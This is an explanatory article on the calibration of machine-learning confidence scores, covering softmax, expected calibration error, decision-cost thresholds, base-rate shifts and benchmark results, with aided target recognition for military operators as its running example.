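# Are Machine-Learning Confidence Scores Calibrated Well Enough to Show to Operators?

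## What a confidence score is and what calibration means

A confidence score is a number, between 0 and 1 or between 0% and 100%, that a machine-learning model gives as the chance that one of its outputs is right. Classifiers are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new inputs into a fixed list of categories, and almost all modern ones produce confidence scores. Armies meet these scores mainly through aided target recognition (AiTR), which is software that detects and labels possible targets in sensor data for a human to judge. For example, when a gunner in an armoured vehicle looks at a thermal image, the software might draw a box round a warm shape and label it "tank, 90%".

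Most people would take a label of "tank, 90%" to mean that nine out of ten boxes with that label hold a tank. If they do, the scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often the labels agree with the ground truth, or what was actually there. If only seven in ten do, the system is overconfident, and a gunner who believes the display will find three times as many wrong boxes as he expects. The gunner is the operator, the person who sees the output and decides or acts on it. Whether the 90% is accurate depends on the system and where it is used, and checking it requires a record of scores and outcomes.

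### How a network arrives at 90%

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number, called a logit, for each category. Logits have no fixed range. The softmax function turns them into scores by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

score of category k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_1 to z_K are the logits of the K categories. Suppose they are 4.0 for "tank", 1.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "background". Their exponentials are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, which sum to 60.7. Dividing each by the sum gives scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the display shows the largest, 0.90.

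Softmax guarantees only that the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call them "pseudoprobabilities" for this reason. Doubling every logit in the example raises the displayed score for "tank" to 0.99, and halving every logit lowers it to 0.68. In both cases the order of the categories stays the same, so the network labels every image as before and its accuracy doesn't change.

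Changes to the image can have the same effect. In *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017), a standard image network gave an ordinary photograph a softmax score of 0.92. The score fell to 0.88 when every pixel value was multiplied by 0.7 and rose to 0.97 when every value was multiplied by 1.3, although the object in the picture was the same. This example covers only one photograph and one network, so it does not show how large the effect usually is. Changing the gain on a thermal camera rescales pixel values in a similar way, unless the software corrects for it.

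A better argument for trusting the scores comes from training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the usual training objective, which penalises a network for giving the true category a low probability, is at its minimum on average only when the outputs equal the true probabilities. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a softmax score would therefore match how often the category is correct. Real training sets are finite, so training doesn't guarantee calibration. Once a network sorts almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower the penalty by raising its scores on them, without a matching gain in accuracy on new images.

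Warnings about softmax scores are common, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reprints a list of them from the past decade. But *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) cites two independent studies in which softmax scores identified a network's mistakes reasonably well. The warnings and the studies can both be right, because a score can separate good outputs from bad ones without matching the probability that an output is correct.

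### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as a condition that must hold for every value p between 0 and 1:

P(correct | score = p) = p

A model is calibrated if, among all its outputs with a score of p, a fraction p is correct. Out of 100 predictions at 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. The fraction that is correct depends on the population of inputs and their true labels, so a model is calibrated with respect to a particular population. A detector that is calibrated on summer desert imagery may not be calibrated in a snowy forest, even if its software hasn't changed.

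Calibration also describes groups of predictions. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single output is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.7 always misses by 0.3 or by 0.7. The gunner's "90%" refers to how often boxes like this one have been right. An object detector gives a position as well as a label, so somebody also has to decide how badly a box may fit before it counts as an error. "Tank" is a correct label even for a friendly tank. A tank that the detector overlooks has no box and no score, so the calculation leaves it out.

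Claims about military systems usually concern accuracy, the share of answers that are right. *The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade*, in The National Interest, reports that General John Murray of Army Futures Command spoke of AiTR identifying enemy targets in milliseconds with 98% accuracy. Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't show whether the wrong 2% appear on the gunner's display with confidence scores of 0.55 or 0.99.

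Discrimination, a third property, is how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones, whatever the scores' numerical values. Four invented detectors, each with 100 boxes, show how a detector can do well on one of accuracy, calibration and discrimination but poorly on another.

| Detector | Scores on the 100 boxes | Right | Accuracy | Calibrated | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
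| Constant | 100 at 0.70 | 70 | 70% | yes | no |
| Inflated | 50 at 0.99, 50 at 0.90 | 45 and 25 | 70% | no | yes |
| Matched | 50 at 0.90, 50 at 0.50 | 45 and 25 | 70% | yes | yes |
| Weak | 50 at 0.60, 50 at 0.20 | 30 and 10 | 40% | yes | yes |

The constant detector is perfectly calibrated, but its score is always 70%, so the operator learns nothing from it about a particular case. The weak detector is wrong more often than right, yet its operator can skip the boxes scored 0.20 and recheck those scored 0.60. The inflated detector ranks its boxes exactly as the matched one does, but a crew that acts on a score of 0.90 will be wrong half the time.

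Relabelling the inflated detector's scores can fix it without changing the network. If the software shows 0.90 instead of 0.99, and 0.50 instead of 0.90, it becomes the matched detector. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, is a simple correction of this kind. Relabelling doesn't help the constant detector, because its scores would still all be the same.

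The Brier score, an older measure, reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. Lane shows that it equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling cases apart, plus a term that depends only on the data. That last term is 0.21 for all three detectors, since each is 70% accurate. The constant detector has no penalty or credit, so its Brier score is 0.21. The matched detector has a credit of 0.04, which lowers its score to 0.17. The inflated detector has the same credit but a penalty of 0.084, so its score is about 0.25. By this measure, the inflated detector is worse than the constant one for an operator who takes the confidence scores at face value, even though its scores carry more information.

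### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

Real systems rarely give two outputs exactly the same score, so analysts check calibration by sorting outputs into bands of similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and comparing the mean score in each band with the share of its outputs that were right. A reliability diagram plots each band's mean score along the bottom and its accuracy up the side. A calibrated system's points follow the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many cases are in each band, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few images.

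The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each band's gap by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over bands of (cases in band / all cases) × (size of the gap between accuracy and mean score)

Take 100 detections. Sixty carry a score of 0.95, and 48 of those are right, which is 80%. Forty carry a score of 0.60, and 24 of those are right, which is 60%. The gap is 0.15 in the upper band and zero in the lower one, so

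ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

The 0.09 is an average across bands. The boxes scored 0.60 were as accurate as their score implied, but those scored 0.95, the ones most likely to prompt action, should have included 3 errors and included 12. Because an average can be small even when one band has a large gap, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, for high-risk uses. Here it is 0.15.

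Both gaps are uncertain because the samples are small. With 60 cases, an observed accuracy of 80% means the true rate could be roughly 70% to 90%. That range excludes 95%, so the overconfidence is probably real. With 40 cases, the lower band's 60% has a margin of about 15 points either way. Its gap of zero is partly luck, and the true gap could be as large as the upper band's 15 points.

### Weaknesses of the measure

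ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bands. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, observe that networks' scores cluster near the top of the scale, so one or two of the usual ten to twenty bands account for most of the ECE. More bands give a finer picture but leave fewer cases in each. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), no default number of bands is best, because every setting strikes a different balance between detail and cases per band.

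Averaging within fixed bands hides miscalibration, so with plenty of data ECE understates the true figure. With little data it tends to overstate it, because chance gaps in either direction count as error. A perfectly calibrated detector with 40 boxes at 0.60 will typically show a gap of about 0.06 by luck. Lane therefore lists as a defect that ECE for the same model falls as the test set grows, which makes figures from test sets of different sizes hard to compare. More refined estimators help, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that no estimator of the squared version of ECE is sure to approach the true value without some assumption about the data.

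Errors inside a band can also cancel. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example in which half the cases in a band score 0.35, the other half score 0.65, and the true rate is 0.5 for all of them. The mean score is also 0.5, so the measured error is zero, although every score is off by 0.15. Narrower bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose that half the boxes in a top band score 0.91 and are always right, while the other half score 0.99 and are right nine times in ten. Mean score and accuracy are both 0.95, but the higher-scoring boxes are less reliable. Scores that are too high at night and too low by day can cancel in the same way.

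The usual form of ECE counts only the top label. If a detector gives "tank" 0.55 and "bus" 0.40, the 0.55 may be well calibrated while the 0.40 is badly wrong, and the chance of a bus matters a good deal in a decision to fire. Nixon and colleagues make the same point about a physician who needs to know how likely the second and third diagnoses are. One response is to show a prediction set, a short list of labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate.

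The standard measure also pools predictions that share a score, whatever their label. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) distinguishes this from a stricter notion that assesses each predicted label separately. If boxes marked "truck, 90%" are right 99% of the time and an equal number marked "tank, 90%" are right 81% of the time, the pooled accuracy is 90% and the scores count as perfectly calibrated, but a gunner who sees a box marked "tank" needs the 81% figure.

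These objections make a measurable difference. Nixon and colleagues corrected a network's scores on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, by replacing each score with the accuracy of its band on held-out data. ECE fell by nearly four fifths, from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error measured separately for each category fell by only about one fifth, from 0.224 to 0.181. Across five image datasets, the ranking of correction methods changed drastically with the choice of measure. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, which suggests there is little agreement on a replacement for ECE. ECE remains the commonly used measure, and a figure reported without the number of bands and the size of the test set deserves some suspicion.

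### Who sees the scores

In the U.S. Army's plans, the operator is often a vehicle crew member or a soldier on foot. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), an experiment by Army and Tufts University researchers with active-duty soldiers, describes the typical cue as an opaque coloured box around the possible target, for use in combat vehicles and head-mounted displays. The boxes in the experiment had no scores. The researchers suggest that a separate mark of uncertainty could go beside the box, so showing operators a number is still partly a proposal. Even a hidden score can affect what operators see, because detection software commonly shows only the boxes whose scores pass a threshold.

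The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* describes an infrared sensor, demonstrated in 2020, whose images pass through AI algorithms before they reach the crew's interface. Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) reported that by December 2025 BAE Systems was preparing to show target recognition on Bradley fighting vehicles at Army exercises. In May 2026 the Pentagon solicited AiTR for use against small drones, first on vehicles' remotely operated gun turrets and later on the weapons of troops on foot. The solicitation requires a human in the loop, according to Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026).

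Drone operators are another group. The Army has tried its target recognition software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona (ExecutiveGov, *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*). It intends small drones to pass threat information to infantry squads without a soldier at the controls. A squad leader who gets a label from a drone may have no independent information to check it against. Lockheed Martin has tested AI target identification on the F-35, whose pilots are in a similar position because modern air combat mostly takes place beyond visual range. Analysts who work through lists of proposed targets have more time in principle, but critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics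 warn*).

Whether any of these people should see a score depends on the score, the conditions of use, and the person reading it. A network's scores may be miscalibrated even on the kind of data it was trained on. Conditions in the field differ from that data, and good data hardly exists for some targets. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) mentions a warning that unfriendly nations hide what their aircraft can do, which leaves the software short of training examples. The person reading the score often has only seconds to decide and already tends to trust or distrust machines, and may accept a wrong prediction scored 0.95 or dismiss a correct one scored 0.60.

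## Theory: when a score is good enough to act on

An operator who sees a score has to decide what to do about the object in the box, even if only to wait. Decision theory provides a rule for making that choice, which also shows how accurate the score needs to be.

### The cost threshold

In the simplest case, the operator either acts on a box, for example by firing at it, or holds back. Let p be the true chance that the object is hostile. The examples here assume software that scores "hostile vehicle" and not "tank", which would include friendly tanks. Let A be the cost of acting when the object is not hostile, and B the cost of holding back when it is. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

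expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × A

expected cost of holding back = p × B

Acting is cheaper when the first line is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B)

If a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed target, then A = 9, B = 1 and the threshold is 0.9.

Medical researchers set out the same rule in the 1970s for deciding when to treat a patient. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) quotes figures for bowel cancer in which missing a cancer is 89 units worse than catching it and a needless procedure does 1 unit of harm, which gives a threshold of 1/90, or about 1%. The rule can also be used to work out the relative harms that a threshold implies. A commander who tells crews to act at 0.95 is treating one wrong engagement as equal to 19 missed targets, whether or not he has thought of it that way.

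The rule assumes that someone knows A and B for the case at hand. If the vehicle in the box is about to fire on a friendly platoon, B might rise from 1 to 9, and the threshold would fall to 0.5. A developer who hides every box below a fixed score has in effect chosen A and B for the crew.

The rule also assumes that the score equals p. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that when scores are calibrated within each of several groups, the same threshold minimises the cost in all of them. A crew could then use 0.9 both by day and by night. If the scores are calibrated only over day and night combined, 0.9 may be wrong for both.

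### What a wrong score costs

Suppose the display shows 0.95 but only 80% of such boxes hold a hostile vehicle. With a threshold of 0.9, an operator who believes the display acts, at an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Holding back would have an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the inaccurate score more than doubles the expected loss.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the general formula. If the score and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold,

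extra cost = (A + B) × distance between the true rate and the threshold

In this example, the extra loss is 10 × 0.10 = 1.0. If the score and the true rate fall on the same side of the threshold, the extra loss is zero, however large the gap between them. A score of 0.60 with a true rate of 0.45 is just as overconfident as a score of 0.95 with a true rate of 0.80, but the operator would hold back at either 0.60 or 0.45, so the error causes no loss.

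Three invented detectors show what this means for ECE.

| Detector | Scores on 100 boxes | True rates | ECE | Extra cost per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the low end | 100 at 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Wrong at the high end | 100 at 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Mostly right | 80 at 0.60, 20 at 0.95 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The detector with the lowest ECE does more harm than one whose ECE is five times as large, so ECE alone cannot establish that a score is good enough to show to operators. That depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on whether errors in the score move it across the threshold for acting.

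ECE is still of some use here. Hullman and colleagues note that it sets an upper limit on how much a decision maker can lose through miscalibration, although they call the limit loose. In this example the limit is (A + B) × ECE, so with an ECE of 0.03 the average extra loss is at most 0.3. If the loss from a wrong shot were 99 instead of 9, the limit for the same ECE would be 3.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues checked the formula on six language models that classified text from 14 hate-speech datasets, using 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. The extra loss it predicted closely tracked what each model gained from recalibration (r² = 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). ECE and three other calibration measures were very poorly related to the gain, because a model can be miscalibrated and still produce the right decision at a particular threshold. Text moderation is very different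 from thermal imagery, but this explanation applies to both.

Several theorists have responded by defining calibration error through decisions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines it as the payoff a person loses by trusting the scores, either in one fixed task or in the worst possible task. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) adds that an analyst must be able to estimate the measure from a small sample. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) classifies the Brier score and accuracy as aligned with decisions and puts ECE in a separate class. An army that can state A and B doesn't need a worst case over all tasks, because it can test a display at its own threshold.

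### When nobody knows how wrong the score is

Usually nobody knows the true rate behind a displayed 0.95. If testing has shown only that no score is off by more than 0.15, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.80 to 1. The expected loss from acting is 1.0 higher than from holding back if the true rate is 0.80, and 1.0 lower if it is 1. Because these two risks are equal at a displayed 0.95, a cautious operator should start acting there rather than at 0.90. If scores could be off by 0.20, the balance point would move to 1, and no score would justify acting on the display alone.

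Rothblum and Yona propose choosing the threshold with the smallest worst-case loss. They show that it differs from the ordinary cost threshold only when one kind of error is much worse than the other, and that it then shifts to avoid the worse kind. In data on patients with brain injuries, they found realistic cases where the adjusted threshold led to better decisions. The method needs a trustworthy limit on the score's calibration error, and a limit measured in one place may not hold in another.

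Many operators also have a third option, which is to look again. Suppose a second look settles the question but brings a loss of 0.5, in time or exposure. It then has the lowest expected loss for any p between 0.5 and about 0.94. An operator who believes the displayed 0.95 will skip the second look and face an expected loss of 1.8 instead of 0.5. With this option there are two thresholds, and the score has to be reliable near both.

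### A change in the base rate

A score can become badly wrong even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose developers test a classifier on 1,000 hostile objects and 1,000 others. It gives a score of 0.90 to 90 of the hostile objects and 10 of the others. Since 90 of those 100 objects are hostile, the score is calibrated.

The army then deploys the detector where only 5% of objects are hostile. Among 2,000 objects there are now 100 hostile ones and 1,900 others. The detector treats each kind as before, so 9% of the hostile objects and 1% of the others get a score of 0.90. That makes 9 hostile objects and 19 others, and the true rate is

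9 / (9 + 19) = 9/28, or about 0.32

An operator who acts on the displayed 0.90 now faces an expected loss of 6.1, against 0.3 for holding back. He would have to wait for a displayed score of about 0.994 to reach a true rate of 0.9. A displayed 0.99 corresponds to a true rate of only 0.84, but a display that rounds to whole percentages shows both scores as 99%.

This is Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence in an image with the share of hostile objects expected beforehand. Where hostile objects are common, the score is too low instead. If 90% of objects are hostile, a displayed 0.90 corresponds to a probability of almost 0.99. The calculation assumes that only the mix of objects has changed. If the hostile vehicles also look different, because of factors such as snow or camouflage, the 9% and the 1% no longer hold, and arithmetic alone can't correct the score.

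Anyone who knows both base rates can correct the score by hand, and there are methods for estimating the new rate from data collected in use. But the operator needs to know whether the software has already made the correction. If a gunner lowers a score because enemy vehicles are rare in his sector, and the score already accounts for that, he will count the same fact twice and hold back too often.

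### What the operator knows and the model doesn't

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two situations that most discussions of calibrated scores conflate. If the operator knows nothing relevant beyond what the model has, a calibrated score is all he needs. They add that decisions would then be best without him, although he may be kept in for liability reasons. If he has relevant information that the model lacks, the score may be a poor guide once he takes that information into account, because the model is calibrated only over the inputs it receives.

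For example, a crew has 100 boxes scored 0.90, and 90 of them are hostile. Twenty of the boxes are on a road that the crew knows friendly vehicles are using, and only 10 of those are hostile. The other 80 are all hostile. If acting on a non-hostile box counts as a loss of 9 and holding back from a hostile one as a loss of 1, acting on every box loses 10 × 9 = 90, and holding back from every box loses 90 × 1 = 90. Acting only on the 80 away from the road loses 10. The score was perfectly calibrated, but it was worth much less than the crew's knowledge of the road. Hullman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the private information settles the decision and the model's inputs are worthless.

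Recalibration doesn't help here, because the score of 0.90 is already correct on average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term "grouping loss" for the loss caused by giving unlike cases the same score, and show that it matters most when the true average is close to the decision threshold. Extra information is therefore worth most for the boxes that are hardest to decide.

Hullman and colleagues conclude that the ideal score would be calibrated with respect to the operator's information as well as the model's. That is a demanding standard because the operator may have information the model lacks. For example, a network that processes thermal images doesn't receive the radio traffic in the turret.

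### Scores that a person can use

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that even perfect calibration does not guarantee that an operator can make the best use of a score by weighing it against his own impression. They assume that a rational person behaves monotonically, meaning that if he would act at some level of his own confidence and some displayed score, he would also act if either were higher. They construct cases in which every monotone way of using the score is worse than the best possible one.

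The table below follows their construction, with numbers chosen to suit the 0.9 threshold. It gives the true chance that the object is hostile in each of six equally common situations.

| Operator's own confidence | Display 0.55 | Display 0.65 | Display 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.35 | – | – |
| Medium | 0.35 | 0.95 | – |
| High | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

Each column averages to the displayed score, so the display is calibrated. The operator's judgement is sound too, since the average chance rises from 0.35 to 0.65 to 0.75 as his confidence grows. But when the display shows 0.65, he should act if he is moderately confident and hold back if he is highly confident, which hardly anyone would do. The best monotone policy is to act only when the score and his confidence are both at their highest. Its average loss is 0.57 per case, compared with 0.40 for the best policy overall.

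The construction is admittedly stylised, but a single reversal of this kind is enough for the proof. The result also holds if the score is the exact probability given all the model's inputs. Finding out how often such reversals happen in practice requires data.

Their condition for a usable score is human alignment. Whenever the operator's confidence and the displayed score are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the true chance of the outcome must be at least as high too. If that holds, some monotone policy does as well as any other policy. If it fails by a small amount, the added loss is also small. With losses of 9 and 1, violations of up to 0.02 add at most 0.29 per case.

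One way to do this is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the operator's confidence. In the table, the software would show a highly confident operator 0.95, 0.35 and 0.95 instead of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.95, and the threshold of 0.9 would then work. The software would need to know how confident he was before he saw the score, and developers would need enough verified cases at each level. An analyst working through a list could enter a first judgement, but a gunner with a few seconds probably couldn't.

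The experimental support is modest. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. In three groups the scores were perfectly calibrated, and the experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. Among players whose first guess was poor, the share who ended on the best guess was at least 0.15 higher in the two better-aligned groups. Recalibrating the scores for the worst-aligned group raised that share by only 0.02. The second comparison is cleaner because both groups saw cards biased in the same way, so an army that realigned its scores could probably expect a benefit closer to 0.02 than to 0.15.

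Alignment may also make a display easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show that under perfect alignment the best policy is to act when the displayed score passes a cut-off that depends on the person's own confidence. Someone learning from experience then has to find one cut-off for each level of confidence, instead of a separate answer for every combination of confidence and score. The proof assumes that the learner finds out the truth after every decision, including decisions to do nothing, but a crew that holds its fire may never learn what the vehicle was.

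All of these arguments assume that outcomes can be checked, at least in principle. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the U.S. Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that this assumption is reasonable for software that identifies enemy vehicles but not for software that drafts plans or predicts what an enemy intends. A failed plan may still have been the best one available, so it is unclear what would have to be true 90% of the time for a 90% score on a plan to be calibrated.

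### The case for ranking alone

There is a good argument that operators don't need calibrated scores at all. An analyst with 100 boxes and time to inspect 20 only needs to know which 20 to open first. That depends on discrimination, meaning how well the scores rank the boxes. Any change that keeps the scores in the same order, even large and uniform overconfidence, leaves the list the same.

The argument also applies, within limits, to decisions to act. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that if the true rate never falls as the score rises, operators lose nothing by using a miscalibrated score, provided they adjust the threshold to correct for the bias. The inflated detector described earlier was right 90% of the time at a score of 0.99, so a crew that needs a true rate of 0.9 can be told to act only on scores of 0.99 or higher.

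But somebody has to know the bias, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that moving the cut-off takes the same verified data as recalibrating the scores, so it saves no effort. Each cut-off also works for only one pair of costs. When the rules of engagement change, the crew needs a new cut-off, which it could work out from A and B if the scores were calibrated. A change in the base rate also moves the cut-off, in the earlier example from 0.90 to 0.994, even though the order of the boxes stays the same.

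A ranking also can't show whether the best case is good enough. In a sector with no enemy vehicles, some box still ranks first. An analyst who opens that box first loses a few minutes, but a gunner who fires at it fires on the wrong target. The argument for ranking is therefore strong when the score only directs attention and a person checks the object by other means. When the score itself is the reason to act, the operator needs to know how often detections with that score are correct, at least near the threshold for acting.

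## Benchmark measurements on familiar data

Most measurements of calibration come from benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled examples. Researchers train a network on one part of a collection and test it on another, so the training and test images come from the same kinds of source and show the same categories in similar proportions. An army that trained and tested a detector on footage from one camera over one training area would also be measuring calibration on familiar data.

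### The overconfidence finding

The current concern about overconfidence dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared an older network with a newer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories. The older network, a five-layer LeNet design from the 1990s, had an average score that closely matched its accuracy. The newer network, a 110-layer ResNet, classified more images correctly, but its average score was far above its accuracy. Its ECE was 0.165, against 0.049 for LeNet.

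The table shows a selection of results from repeating the measurement on other image and text datasets, before and after temperature scaling. ECE is measured over 15 bands.

| Test data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 categories) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 categories) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
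| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | DenseNet, 161 layers | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Bird photographs, 200 species | ResNet, 50 layers | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| News articles, 20 topics | Averaging network | 0.080 | 0.041 |

Before repair, most combinations had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. After it, every image network was below 0.024.

The house-number network had a very low ECE, but it was wrong on only 2% of images. Since no score can exceed 1, a network with 98% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 0.02 on average. A low ECE on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the same design will be well calibrated on harder images.

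### Suspected causes

To look for causes, Guo and colleagues varied one feature of a network at a time. Adding layers or making them wider raised ECE substantially. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to speed up training. A six-layer network was slightly more accurate with batch normalisation than without it, but worse calibrated.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely, had the opposite effect. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much of it as earlier ones. When the researchers increased it in a 110-layer network, calibration kept improving well after accuracy had peaked. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore set it too low for the best calibration.

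The fourth possible cause of miscalibration is the training objective described earlier, log-loss, which is −ln(score of the true category) for each example. It keeps falling as the network raises its scores for examples it already gets right. During part of training on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log-loss on test images rose, so the network's probabilities got worse even as it chose labels more accurately. Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of the four features causes miscalibration.

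Newer work supports the point about long training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked ECE while training a ResNet, a newer type of image network, and the language model Llama3-8B. In all three, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose while accuracy barely improved. To prevent this rise, they keep a copy of the early network and penalise the final one for departing from the copy's scores. With a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this cut ECE from 0.092 to 0.013 without any loss of accuracy. However, their main comparisons leave out temperature scaling, which had also brought a different ResNet to 0.013 on CIFAR-100 nine years earlier, without retraining.

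### Temperature scaling and its relatives

Temperature scaling adds its one constant, a positive number T called the temperature, to the softmax formula:

score of category k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

If two categories have logits 4 and 1, the top score is 0.95 at temperature T = 1. At T = 2 the logits become 2 and 0.5, and the top score drops to 0.82. The first category still has the higher score, so the label is unchanged. A temperature below 1 raises the top score.

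To choose T, a developer runs the trained network on labelled images held out from training, saves the logits, and finds the value of T that gives the lowest average log-loss. Suppose there are ten held-out images, each with logits of 4 and 1, and the top label is right on eight of them. The average log-loss is 0.65 at T = 1, 0.50 at T = 2 and 0.54 at T = 4. It is lowest at about T = 2.16, where the displayed score is 0.80, equal to the share of top labels that were right. The search takes a fraction of a second because T is the only number to find.

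Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, tried a simpler rule, which sets T so that the average score on the held-out images equals the accuracy on them. Across eight pairings of network and image collection, the two rules gave nearly the same temperatures and nearly the same ECE. All the temperatures were above 1, so all eight networks had been overconfident. The fit lowered one network's ECE from 0.199 to 0.053, but another's, with a fitted temperature of 1.07, fell only from 0.053 to 0.046. A single temperature can't do much for a network whose scores are too high in some bands and too low in others.

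Platt scaling is an older method for a single yes-or-no score. It fits two numbers, a multiplier a and an offset b:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The offset matters for the inflated detector described earlier, whose scores of 0.99 and 0.90 should have been 0.90 and 0.50. The logits of those scores are 4.6 and 2.2. A temperature that corrects the first score lowers the second only to 0.74. Platt scaling with a = 0.92 and b = −2.01 corrects both.

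Vector scaling gives each category its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling also lets every logit influence every category. With 100 categories, vector scaling fits 200 numbers and matrix scaling fits 10,100. On the 110-layer ResNet, vector scaling did as well as temperature scaling, but matrix scaling raised ECE from 0.165 to 0.255 because it overfitted 5,000 held-out images.

Isotonic regression can apply a correction of any shape, as long as a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. It sorts the held-out outputs by score, groups them into steps, and sets each step's corrected score to the share of its outputs that were right. The result can be overconfident at the top of the scale, where an operator is most likely to act. If the 30 highest-scoring held-out detections are all right, the corrected score for that step is exactly 1, although 30 out of 30 is compatible with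 a true rate of about 0.90. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested this on 15 datasets with classifiers built from decision trees. By its measure, scores were overconfident on 6 datasets before any correction, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. Some wrong outputs ended up with scores at or near 100%.

All of these methods assume that the held-out images and the later ones come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state for their own tests. These benchmarks can show that a repair takes little computation and works on data like the data used to fit it, but judging how reliable a detector's scores are in the field requires tests under changed conditions.

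### Newer image models

Later measurements found that more accurate networks are not always worse calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks in the 2017 study. The Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them with a design first developed for language, was among the best.

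Model size did not explain the difference. Within most families, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE, as the 2017 finding would predict, but also made fewer errors. At any given accuracy, the Vision Transformers were better calibrated than a family of enlarged ResNets. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference either. One ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively, after temperature scaling. The researchers suspect that architecture matters most, since the best-calibrated families did not use convolution, the sliding filters that ResNets rely on.

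*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested models available as of 2021. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested later models on ImageNet and found underconfidence instead of overconfidence in three of them, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094. If almost all of that error was underconfidence, its average score was about 0.77. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference, reducing ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

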